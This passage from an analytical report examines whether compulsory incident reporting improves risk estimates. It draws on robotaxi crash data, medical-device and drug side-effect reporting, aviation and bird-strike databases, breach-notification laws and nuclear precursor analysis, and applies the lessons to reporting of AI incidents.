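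Police records supplied the human side of the comparison, but people report only some of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore asked of each of the 736 crashes whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles ≈ 1.28 per million miles

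Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles ≈ 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways (95% confidence interval about 60% to 75% lower). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

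Crashes involving injury were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the share of crashes that injured someone was 66% for human drivers, 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers. By this estimate, empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

### The dispute over unreported human crashes

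Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that Americans fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that cause injury. Robotaxi companies have to report far more of theirs, and their cars' sensors record what happened. The study's figures show that comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers therefore depend heavily on how researchers allow for this difference.

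| What is counted | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo: all 372 driverless crashes | 7.4 |
| Waymo: 64 that a person would or might report | 1.28 |
| Waymo: 25 that a person would clearly report | 0.50 |
| Human drivers: crashes known to the police | 4.06 |
| Human drivers: if the police learn of only half | 8.1 |

Someone who compared the first row with the fourth would conclude that Waymo's cars crash about 80% more often than people do. The researchers reach the opposite conclusion only by excluding 308 minor Waymo crashes. That is reasonable, because many were contacts that a human driver would probably have ignored, but it makes the result depend heavily on the researchers' judgement.

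A 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues instead added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Over 7.1 million miles, they found that Waymo's police-reported crash rate was 55% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 80% lower. Teoh and colleagues call the adjustment reasonable but object that it assumes people's unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies report. Researchers can also compare only crashes with serious injuries or inflated airbags, which people usually report, but this leaves few cases.

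Teoh and colleagues relied on crash descriptions written by the companies. They checked their judgements against a separate part of the federal form that indicates whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that their method, if anything, overstates how many crashes reached the police. But the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, so the method looks less conservative than they suggest. Their finding still holds, because raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would give 1.45 crashes per million miles, which is 64% below the human rate.

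Jang finds a similar problem with the descriptions, using a language model to apply a written version of the "reasonable person" test to a larger set of crashes. For 512 of them, the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. The model classified 240 of these as not worth reporting, and 237 of those 240 descriptions never mentioned the police. A researcher who reads only the descriptions will miss many of the crashes for which a police agency was named.

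Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports or a reporting duty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison published by Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Against newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles, to the end of June 2026.

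These estimates differ in size, but they agree in direction, which is persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses. They are not fully independent, since they all use mileage from Waymo. The federal order does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo publishes its figures voluntarily, so the best-known result from compulsory crash data also depends on voluntary disclosure. Cruise had to report its crashes too, and Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of them reportable or possibly reportable, but without its mileage they could not calculate a comparable crash rate. Insurers have the same difficulty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses Waymo's published mileage as the exposure base for its pricing model.

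### What analysts can learn without mileage

Crash reports can still support some comparisons when exposure is unknown. Jang asked whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, rather than how often they crash. Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 distinct incidents, 828 of which were from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported crashes was available.

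Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 0.19 to 0.56 times. The figures are ranges because Jang tried different definitions of which crashes are serious enough to compare. Both results held under every definition, although the result for turning crashes depends more on how accurately the language model classified them.

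For rear-end crashes, Jang used quasi-induced exposure. A car's chance of being hit from behind depends largely on how much it is driven, so the number of times a group of cars is hit can stand in for the distance it drives. Among human drivers, each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. If driverless cars cause others to hit them by braking abruptly, the ratio will make them look safer than they are. Jang looked for signs of this in the cars' movements at impact and found none.

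This analysis shows the value of a detailed compulsory record, since few news reports would give the position and movement of each car. An insurer could not use it to estimate the number of crashes per mile. It also provides little information about companies other than Waymo, which accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes.

Jang's work also shows how easily an analyst can misread the federal data. Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so selecting only the first category produces a dataset that is 99.8% Waymo. Tows can also mislead, because companies tow automated cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. In the full set of incidents, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars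 appear to have about ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

### Gaps in the federal data

The federal record is weakest for driver assistance, the technology most drivers are likely to use. Robotaxi companies own their cars and receive data from their sensors, but manufacturers sell their cars with driver assistance, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that they may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically and almost immediately, while others rely on complaints, so a manufacturer with better monitoring may report more crashes even if its cars are safer. NHTSA tells users not to treat the data as statistically representative.

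The order does not require manufacturers to report mileage or fleet size for these cars either, so analysts don't know the exposure or the reporting rate. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 amendment for narrowing the record further. Under the amendment, manufacturers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed a tow.

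Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions, and some companies had blacked out the entire text.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee full reports. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. The agency looks for omissions by comparing company reports with police records, news stories and complaints, so the compulsory record partly depends on the sources it is supposed to improve on.

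Changes in the reporting rules make trends harder to follow. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. The $1,000 threshold has since removed many cases of another vehicle lightly bumping a stationary robotaxi, so reports per mile could fall after that date even if safety did not improve. The change also brings the federal data closer to police records and saves researchers work, since Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a police report. NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare.

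Several of these gaps reflect the purpose of the order. NHTSA describes it as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. In May 2026 the agency declined to add mileage or near misses to the reporting requirements, partly because of the extra burden on companies, and said that it could request mileage during an investigation. It also reported that the driver-assistance data had informed many investigations. The reports have therefore helped a regulator identify hazards, even where nobody can calculate a rate from them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as driverless fleets expand.

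### Medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposes a broader reporting duty for medical devices, including those with AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again, so the duty covers some near misses, which NHTSA chose to leave out. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

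Even so, the FDA warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs or whether one device is safer than another. Many events go unreported, and the reports do not show how often people use a device. The same two unknowns prevent analysts from calculating an incident rate for driver assistance.

AI errors are probably harder to detect in medicine than on the road. A robotaxi's owner will usually know about a collision within minutes, but if a hospital's AI tool misses a small tumour on a scan, nothing appears to malfunction. The patient may return a year later with advanced cancer, and the doctor may have no reason to reopen the old scan or suspect the software. If nobody connects the error to the tool, the manufacturer cannot report it. Even if the doctor does suspect the tool, someone would have to work out whether a radiologist would have seen the tumour, and whether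 the radiologist on duty had relied on the tool.

Waymo's crash rate was measurable because the company could detect its crashes, published its mileage and operated in cities where police records provided an imperfect benchmark for human drivers. Compulsory reporting supplied only the crash reports. For a medical device, the equivalents would be the number of scans it had read, systematic follow-up of patients, and the error rate of doctors working without it. Hospitals could collect all of this, but a rule that requires reports only after someone notices harm would not make them.

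Chatbots fall between the two cases. A company can count its chatbot's conversations as precisely as Waymo counts miles, but it seldom learns what a user did after the conversation ended.

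## Did compulsory reporting improve risk estimates in other industries?

Aviation, medicine and data security have all had reporting duties for more than two decades, though the duties bind different people. Aviation authorities require reports of every accident but rely on voluntary reports for many other events. US drug makers must report the side effects they hear about, but reporting is voluntary for the doctors who see them. US companies that lose customers' personal data must tell those customers.

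Compulsory reporting can improve risk estimates without making an industry safer. It can also prevent accidents without producing a rate that anyone could use in a risk model.

### Accident reports and confidential reports in aviation

US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, if an accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. They must also report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Crashes are hard to hide and the authorities know how much flying takes place, so analysts can calculate an accident rate with some confidence. But airlines have so few accidents that the rate gives little idea of what might cause the next one.

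Aviation depends on people to admit to mistakes that did no harm. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential and voluntary scheme that NASA has run since 1976. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of Denmark's civil aviation authority, traces the first US reporting system to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet hit high ground on its approach to Washington and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned only its own pilots, and a duty to report accidents would not have covered the near miss.

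NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. It gives pilots a personal reason to disclose errors that nobody else may have noticed. A legal duty to report such errors would be hard to enforce, because a regulator cannot punish a pilot for not reporting an event it has never heard of.

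Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed AI regulation, repeats a claim that ASRS drastically reduced the fatality rate in US aviation, but gives no source. Airlines were also installing ground-proximity alarms in those years, so the claim would be hard to prove. ASRS also does not supply rates. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem shows only the minimum number of times it happened.

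Denmark tried combining compulsory reporting with confidentiality. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reporting compulsory, banned the authority from disclosing reports, and barred the prosecution of people on the basis of what they had reported. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. The authority also began to receive many reports of a type of air traffic control event that had previously gone unreported.

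Because all three changes came at once, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from making reporting compulsory. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of that level (0.5 × 1.75), so the law may mainly have reversed the damage done to reporting in 1997.

The Danish reports revealed many cases that could have led to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Among private pilots, the authority traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and it ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and finally 9 in 2006. The campaign probably caused the rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall looks more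 like a real improvement, since the system still received about 3,700 reports a year on all subjects, though Christensen doesn't give the number of private flights.

Fear of blame persisted elsewhere in Europe. Paul Wilson of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, guessed in FlightGlobal's *The barrier to open ATM incident reporting* that for every incident a controller reported, more than ten went unreported.

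### Bird strikes under voluntary and compulsory rules

Collisions between aircraft and wildlife are a more direct test of whether only compulsory reporting can produce adequate data. US airports, airlines and pilots report these strikes voluntarily to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The biologist Richard Dolbeer estimated in 2015 that the FAA's database had captured 91% of all strikes, and 93% of damaging strikes, on commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger service from 2009 to 2013. His report concluded that the data was good enough to follow national trends without compulsory reporting, according to Aviation Today's *FAA wildlife strike report sees increased reporting* (2015).

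The system was partly compulsory. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) states that air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of since January 2012. Wei and Heim, who discuss the case as a lesson for AI, note that these staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Without the reports they supplied, the database would still have held about 85% of the strikes (0.91 × 0.93). The case therefore counts against the claim that data improves only when reporting is compulsory.

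It is a favourable case, though. Certified airports with hazardous wildlife must by law assess the problem and plan how to manage it, so they already employ people to look for birds, and a dead gull on a runway is easy to find. The 91% also covers only the best-monitored part of aviation. Dolbeer put the share of all wildlife strikes that were reported at 47%, up from 42% in an earlier period. Dolbeer also helped to build the system being judged, having co-written the database's annual reports since 1995.

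The FAA's wildlife strike database shows how analysts can distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting. The FAA divides the number of strikes by the number of take-offs and landings, and counts damaging strikes separately.

| Strikes per 100,000 movements | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aircraft, certified airports: all reported | 12.70 | 41.29 | × 3.3 |
| Commercial aircraft, certified airports: damaging | 1.40 | 1.46 | × 1.04 |
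| Private and business aircraft, smaller airports: all reported | 0.79 | 3.02 | × 3.8 |
| Private and business aircraft, smaller airports: damaging | 0.26 | 0.46 | × 1.8 |

People are more likely to report a bird strike that damages the aircraft than a harmless one, so damaging strikes are a better measure of the real danger. For commercial aircraft, damaging strikes hardly changed while total reported strikes tripled, so most of the rise came from fuller reporting of harmless strikes. At the smaller airports, damaging strikes rose by 77%, which may include a real increase in danger.

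Between 2000 and 2015, recorded wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft doubled, while damaging strikes within 1,500 feet of the ground fell from 398 to 259. *The National Wildlife Strike Database* (Dolbeer, Begier and Weller, 2018) describes news reports that took the rise in recorded strikes to mean the problem was getting worse.

The FAA also cites the average weight of birds in the database, which fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, as it would be expected to if people had begun to report small birds as well as large ones. But the average includes only birds identified to species, and the share of birds identified this way rose from under 30% in the 1990s to 60% in 2024. Better identification of small birds could have lowered the average by itself.

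The database is a strong source for modelling how likely a strike is to cause damage. Dolbeer and colleagues report that 49% of strikes involving Canada geese damaged the aircraft, against 8% for ring-billed gulls and under 1% for swallows. An airport can multiply these rates by the number of each species it sees near its runways to decide which birds to deal with first.

The database is much weaker on cost. Only a quarter of the reports that mention damage give a repair cost. The FAA estimates losses of $248 million a year for 1990 to 2024 by applying the average loss to the incidents with no figure. A machine-learning analysis by Altringer and colleagues (2021) put the minimum at $54.3 million a year for 1990 to 2018. An insurer would therefore know quite well how often commercial aircraft hit birds, but could still be wrong about the total cost by a factor of four.

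Some questions remain open even with 354,564 reports. *Composition or encounter?* (Kolomiiets, 2026) found that in 22 of 23 species, strikes above 500 feet were more likely to cause damage than lower ones, with odds of damage 3.6 times as high in the median species. Aircraft may hit birds harder at height, or harmless strikes there may go unreported more often because no carcass lands on the runway for staff to find. Kolomiiets concludes that a voluntary record cannot show which explanation is right. A compulsory one might not either, because it would still lack the strikes that nobody noticed.

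Britain's bird-strike rules allow a before-and-after test of compulsory reporting. Until January 2004, they required reports only of strikes that caused damage. Since then pilots have had to report all strikes. *The Completeness and Accuracy of Birdstrike Reporting in the UK* (2006), which consultants prepared for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, compares the years before and after the change. The consultants had no independent count of strikes, so they used the ratio of minor to serious reports to judge how complete reporting was. Suppose there are 300 minor strikes and 10 serious ones each year, and pilots always report the serious ones. If they also report 150 of the minor strikes, the ratio is 15. If they report only 100, it falls to 10, even though the number of strikes hasn't changed.

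The actual ratio fell markedly before 2004 and recovered once the duty took effect. The consultants could think of no change in aircraft or bird populations large enough to explain this, so they concluded that reporting had been getting worse until the duty reversed the trend. They suspected that pilots had kept reporting to their airlines but that some airlines had not passed the reports on, partly because of trouble with new electronic systems. If so, the duty worked by making those airlines fix the way they forwarded reports.

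The consultants had only two years of data from after the change, and the authority was also trying to raise awareness of bird strikes during the period they studied. Later figures suggest that the improvement lasted. The authority received 1,477 reports of confirmed strikes in 2008, 40% more than in 2003, according to International Airport Review's *The birdstrike risk*. Another article in the same publication says that reports more than doubled after the change and takes this as a sign of earlier under-reporting. The two figures may differ because the new duty also covers suspected strikes.

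Voluntary reporting improved in the United States, but in Britain it deteriorated until the law changed. The American record took decades of outreach and an industry that wanted the data. Companies can build a good record without a legal duty to report, but a duty seems to offer some protection when they stop paying attention.

### Side effects of medicines

Reporting of side effects is "spontaneous", meaning that it begins when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine caused a problem and chooses to report it. In the United States they can report it to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has a legal duty to report only after somebody has volunteered the information. It must then send the report to the FDA within 15 days if the reaction is serious and missing from the drug's label, and it must summarise other reports periodically.

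Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that reporting systems missed a median of 94% of drug side effects. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. To correct for this, an analyst would have to multiply the number of reports by anything from about 6 to 50, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate of the rate.

Extending the duty to doctors does not necessarily solve the problem. Swedish law obliged doctors to report serious reactions, but when Bäckström, Mjörndal and Dahlqvist (2004) checked hospital records, they found that doctors had not reported 86% of them. This is probably the strongest evidence that a duty alone does not produce a complete record. Doctors are busy, may not suspect the drug, and are unlikely to be found out if they don't report.

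Regulators nevertheless get useful information from these reports by comparing them with one another. They ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug:

reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose liver failure appears in 0.5% of reports about all other drugs. The table shows how the ratio changes for an imaginary new drug.

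| | Liver failure reports | All reports on the drug | Share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 400 | 5% | 10 |
| Twice as many patients take it | 40 | 800 | 5% | 10 |
| Doctors report half as many of its side effects | 10 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| News coverage triples reports of liver failure | 60 | 440 | 13.6% | 27 |
| The drug also causes a great deal of nausea | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 1 |

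The second and third rows show why the method works without a denominator. Exposure and the general reporting rate affect the top and bottom of the drug's share equally, so they cancel out. The method fails in the last two rows because publicity about one reaction inflates the ratio with no change in the danger, and many reports about something trivial can hide a real problem. A rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001 therefore flags a drug and reaction for review only if there are at least three cases, the ratio is two or more, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

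A ratio of 10 gives the regulator a reason to investigate the drug, but it does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Researchers need patient records or a trial to estimate the risk. Regulators do sometimes act on case reports without waiting for better evidence. In 2016, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson reviewed 462 medicines that authorities or manufacturers had withdrawn because of side effects, and found that anecdotal reports supplied the evidence in 72% of cases.

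The same comparison could help with AI, where usage figures are often missing. If reports about self-harm made up 10% of all reports about one chatbot and 1% of those about its competitors, a regulator would have reason to investigate, even without knowing how many people used each one. The regulator would need reports that classify harms in the same way, and enough of them to make the percentages meaningful.

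### Data breaches

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had such a law. These laws require companies to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal information, and many also require companies to notify a state official. Before the laws existed, a company that lost customers' data had little reason to announce it, so the surge in publicly known breaches in the mid-2000s was probably due more to disclosure than to a sudden rise in theft, although no reliable earlier count exists to confirm this.

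The notices gave researchers data to model. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest analysed ten years of US breaches from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. They found that the daily number of breaches followed a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more clustering than pure chance would produce. The number of records lost in each breach followed a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. Neither the frequency nor the typical size of breaches had grown over the decade. The giant breaches that made headlines were about as large as the breaches such a distribution would occasionally produce.

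Of the three industries, breach reporting is the clearest case of compulsory disclosure supplying a risk model with data that hardly existed before. The trend is less certain than the shape of the distributions. More states adopted laws during the period, which should have raised the reporting rate, so the true number of breaches could have fallen while the reported count stayed flat.

Breach notification laws did less to improve estimates of loss, because notices to customers describe the missing data but seldom include what the breach cost the company. In a 2016 study of commercially collected records, Sasha Romanosky found that the median data breach cost about $170,000 and the average nearly $6 million, but only a minority of the records included a cost. Insurers could supply some of the missing figures by pooling their claims data.

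Lawmakers wanted data breach notification laws to reduce harm. They reasoned, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), that companies would protect data better if a breach threatened their reputation or exposed them to lawsuits, and that customers who knew about a breach could protect themselves. The paper calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

The best-known test is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which used US Federal Trade Commission data to follow identity theft as states adopted the laws at different times. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a 2008 draft estimated a reduction of 2%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*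 quotes the draft's conclusion that there was "no statistically significant effect". Because the estimate changed so much between versions of the study, it should not be given much weight.

Even if the laws worked, their measured effect would probably be small, for two reasons. First, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that 35% or less of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, so a law that prevented a fifth of those would reduce the total by at most 7%. Second, the Commission's figures come from consumers' complaints, and a breach notice may prompt a victim to complain, so the law itself could hide part of a fall in identity theft. If identity theft fell by 10% while the share of victims who complained rose from 10% to 11%, complaints would fall by only 1%.

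An average effect also combines very different laws. A later study by Aniket Kesari, described in the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, distinguishes laws by whether companies must inform a regulator, who can enforce the duty to notify, and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. Whether companies must inform a regulator matters for risk modelling because letters to individual customers form a dataset only if somebody collects them.

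### Conditions for success, and how AI differs

The wildlife database came closest to what a risk modeller needs, but much of its success had little to do with whether reporting was compulsory. Bird strikes leave physical evidence, and the FAA knows how many aircraft take off and land. Department of Agriculture specialists check each report and enter it in a standard format with more than 90 fields, and the Smithsonian Institution identifies the remains for free. Medicine has no comparable way to detect every case, and requiring doctors in Sweden and manufacturers in the United States to report did not make up for that.

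People also have to believe that reporting is safe and worthwhile. Some British airports feared that others would use a high number of bird strikes against them, and operators told the CAA's consultants that they wanted more feedback on what the reports had shown. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies accountable for them, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. US aviation does this, with compulsory accident reports and at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

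That arrangement is harder to copy for AI. Protecting a pilot from suspension after an honest mistake does the public little harm, but shielding an AI company from liability could leave the people it harmed without compensation. Legislators could more easily protect individual engineers and safety staff, whose position is closer to a pilot's.

Information about AI harm is also more scattered. An airport and an airline can usually establish between them that a bird hit an aircraft. With AI, the developer may know how the model behaved, the deployer may know what it was connected to, and only the user may know what happened next. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the record. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would miss much of what deployers and users know.

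Incident records also go out of date faster for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because developers keep replacing their models. Analysts can pool 35 years of bird strikes to estimate the damage a Canada goose does to an aircraft, because geese weigh about the same now as they did in 1990. Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate the probability of a reactor accident, and the plants they regulate stay largely the same for decades.

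AI companies can find unreported cases more easily than airlines or hospitals can. An airline cannot go back and find bird strikes that nobody noticed, and a hospital would have to reopen thousands of patient files. An AI company that has kept its logs can search them for similar cases as soon as it confirms one failure. The results could show how many such cases had gone unreported, which the British consultants could only infer from the ratio of minor to serious strikes.

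## Can incident reports help estimate disasters that have not happened?

Bird strikes and car crashes happen often enough for analysts to count them, but many researchers worry most about AI disasters that have not yet happened, such as someone using an AI system to start a pandemic. A sceptic could accept that compulsory reporting would improve estimates of how often AI systems issue mistaken refunds or give bad medical advice, but doubt that thousands of reports of such mistakes would help estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

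The objection is strong when a disaster would have causes that everyday failures lack, but weaker when the same fault can be harmless or disastrous depending on what else goes wrong. For example, a backup pump that fails during a routine test at a nuclear plant could also have failed during an emergency. The US nuclear regulator has spent more than four decades estimating risk from such events, and its experience is a useful guide to how near-miss reports could help estimate risk from AI.

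### What a clean record can show

An absence of disasters is evidence of safety, but weak evidence unless the record is long. Suppose that each system has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a year, and that the systems fail independently. Call one system in use for one year a system-year. The chance of getting through n system-years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

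(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 system-years without a disaster, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100 a year. Few people would tolerate a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, yet a clean record of that length cannot rule it out. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 system-years without a disaster.

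The nuclear industry learned this in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, US reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, and people usually took such a record to mean that the annual risk per reactor was at most 1 in 500. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) points out that the risk could have been higher. Even at an annual risk of 1 in 300, there would have been a 19% chance of no catastrophe in 500 reactor-years. With 95% confidence, the record could rule out only risks above about 1 in 167.

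AI systems also violate the assumption that trials are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. If a single flaw in one model would make all 300 businesses using it fail together, a year of their use counts as one trial, not 300. Three models with unrelated flaws would provide three trials, and after a year without failures the upper bound on the annual probability of failure would be 63% (the 3 ÷ n shortcut does not work for so few trials).

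### Turning near misses into a rate

Precursor analysis gets more information from the same period by using near misses. In its simplest form, it multiplies two numbers:

expected disasters per year = near misses per year × probability that a near miss becomes a disaster

Suppose an industry has 12 near misses a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The expected rate is 0.012 disasters a year, or about one every 83 years. The industry could make that estimate after one year, but the 3 ÷ n bound would fall to 0.012 only after 250 years without a disaster.

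The estimate will be too low if companies leave near misses unreported. If they report only a quarter, the analyst sees three a year instead of twelve and calculates a rate of 0.003 disasters a year, or one every 333 years, which makes the industry look four times as safe as it is. An analyst can follow a trend as long as the share reported stays steady, but needs to know what that share is to make this estimate. Making near misses reportable, as some have proposed, would improve the estimate only if somebody also checked how many went unreported.

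### What the US nuclear regulator found

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. In 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a reactor disaster by tracing possible faults to their consequences. A committee that reviewed the study recommended making more use of data from operating plants, the NRC's chairman recalled at a briefing on the programme's first results.

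Some near misses come closer to disaster than others, so the programme's analysts assess each event separately. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, they calculate either the probability that the event would have led to core damage or how much it raised that probability. They consider how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The backup generators fail in 1 of 100 such cases, a steam-driven pump then fails in 1 of 50, and the staff then fail to restore power in time in 1 of 200. Multiplying the three gives a one-in-a-million probability of core damage.

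That is also roughly the level at which the NRC calls an event a precursor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, which yielded nine precursors. They identified a tenth from an inspection finding about a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the operator had filed no event report. Even in an industry with strict reporting duties, staff would have missed one of that year's ten precursors if they had relied on event reports alone.

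Many alarming events fell below the threshold. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and NRC staff judged the safety significance very low. A faulty generator that nobody noticed for three months was a greater risk, though a journalist might reasonably have found the valve error more dramatic.

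The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If those two were equally serious, losing either report would have cut the estimate by about a third, while losing ten average reports from the other 72 would have cut it by about 5%. For estimating the risk of disasters, it is therefore much more useful to capture the few worst near misses reliably than to capture most of the minor ones.

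The earlier years show the same pattern. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), a memo to the NRC's chairman, examined precursors from 1969 to 1990. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco made up 86% of the total for 1978. Three Mile Island accounted for nearly all of the 1979 total, although that year had 34 precursors. Events this serious did not recur in the 1980s, but less serious ones continued at a fairly constant rate, so someone who only counted near misses could have missed the improvement.

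Taylor attributed much of it to changes that regulators and companies made after Three Mile Island, but acknowledged that nobody could prove the connection. One change made the backup supply of cooling water 5 to 100 times as reliable. The programme identified which failures had brought plants closest to disaster, which was what safety engineers most wanted from it.

Its value as a source of probabilities is less certain. Taylor was confident about the downward trend but warned that the absolute figures had "large uncertainties". Analysts used generic failure rates for the many plants that had no risk model of their own, and left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. Changes in reporting rules made trends in the less serious events hard to interpret. Thirteen years after the programme began, NRC staff were still trying to work out whether they could use precursors to estimate the industry's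 actual overall risk.

### Why the method is harder to apply to AI

The probability that a near miss becomes a disaster is much harder to estimate for AI than for a reactor. Engineers know which pumps and generators would have to fail for a power cut to melt the core, and they have test records for them. If a chatbot gives a user part of a recipe for a dangerous virus before a filter stops it, the chance of disaster depends on the user's intentions, skill and access to a laboratory, and nobody has comparable data on those. Jackson and colleagues note that the nuclear methods depend on engineers identifying most possible failures in advance, which is a poor fit for general-purpose AI.

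Better reporting can't remove this uncertainty. If one expert puts the chance of disaster per near miss at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, then with 12 near misses a year, their estimates are 0.12 and 0.00012 disasters a year. These differ by a factor of 1,000, while the missing reports in the earlier example changed the answer by a factor of four.

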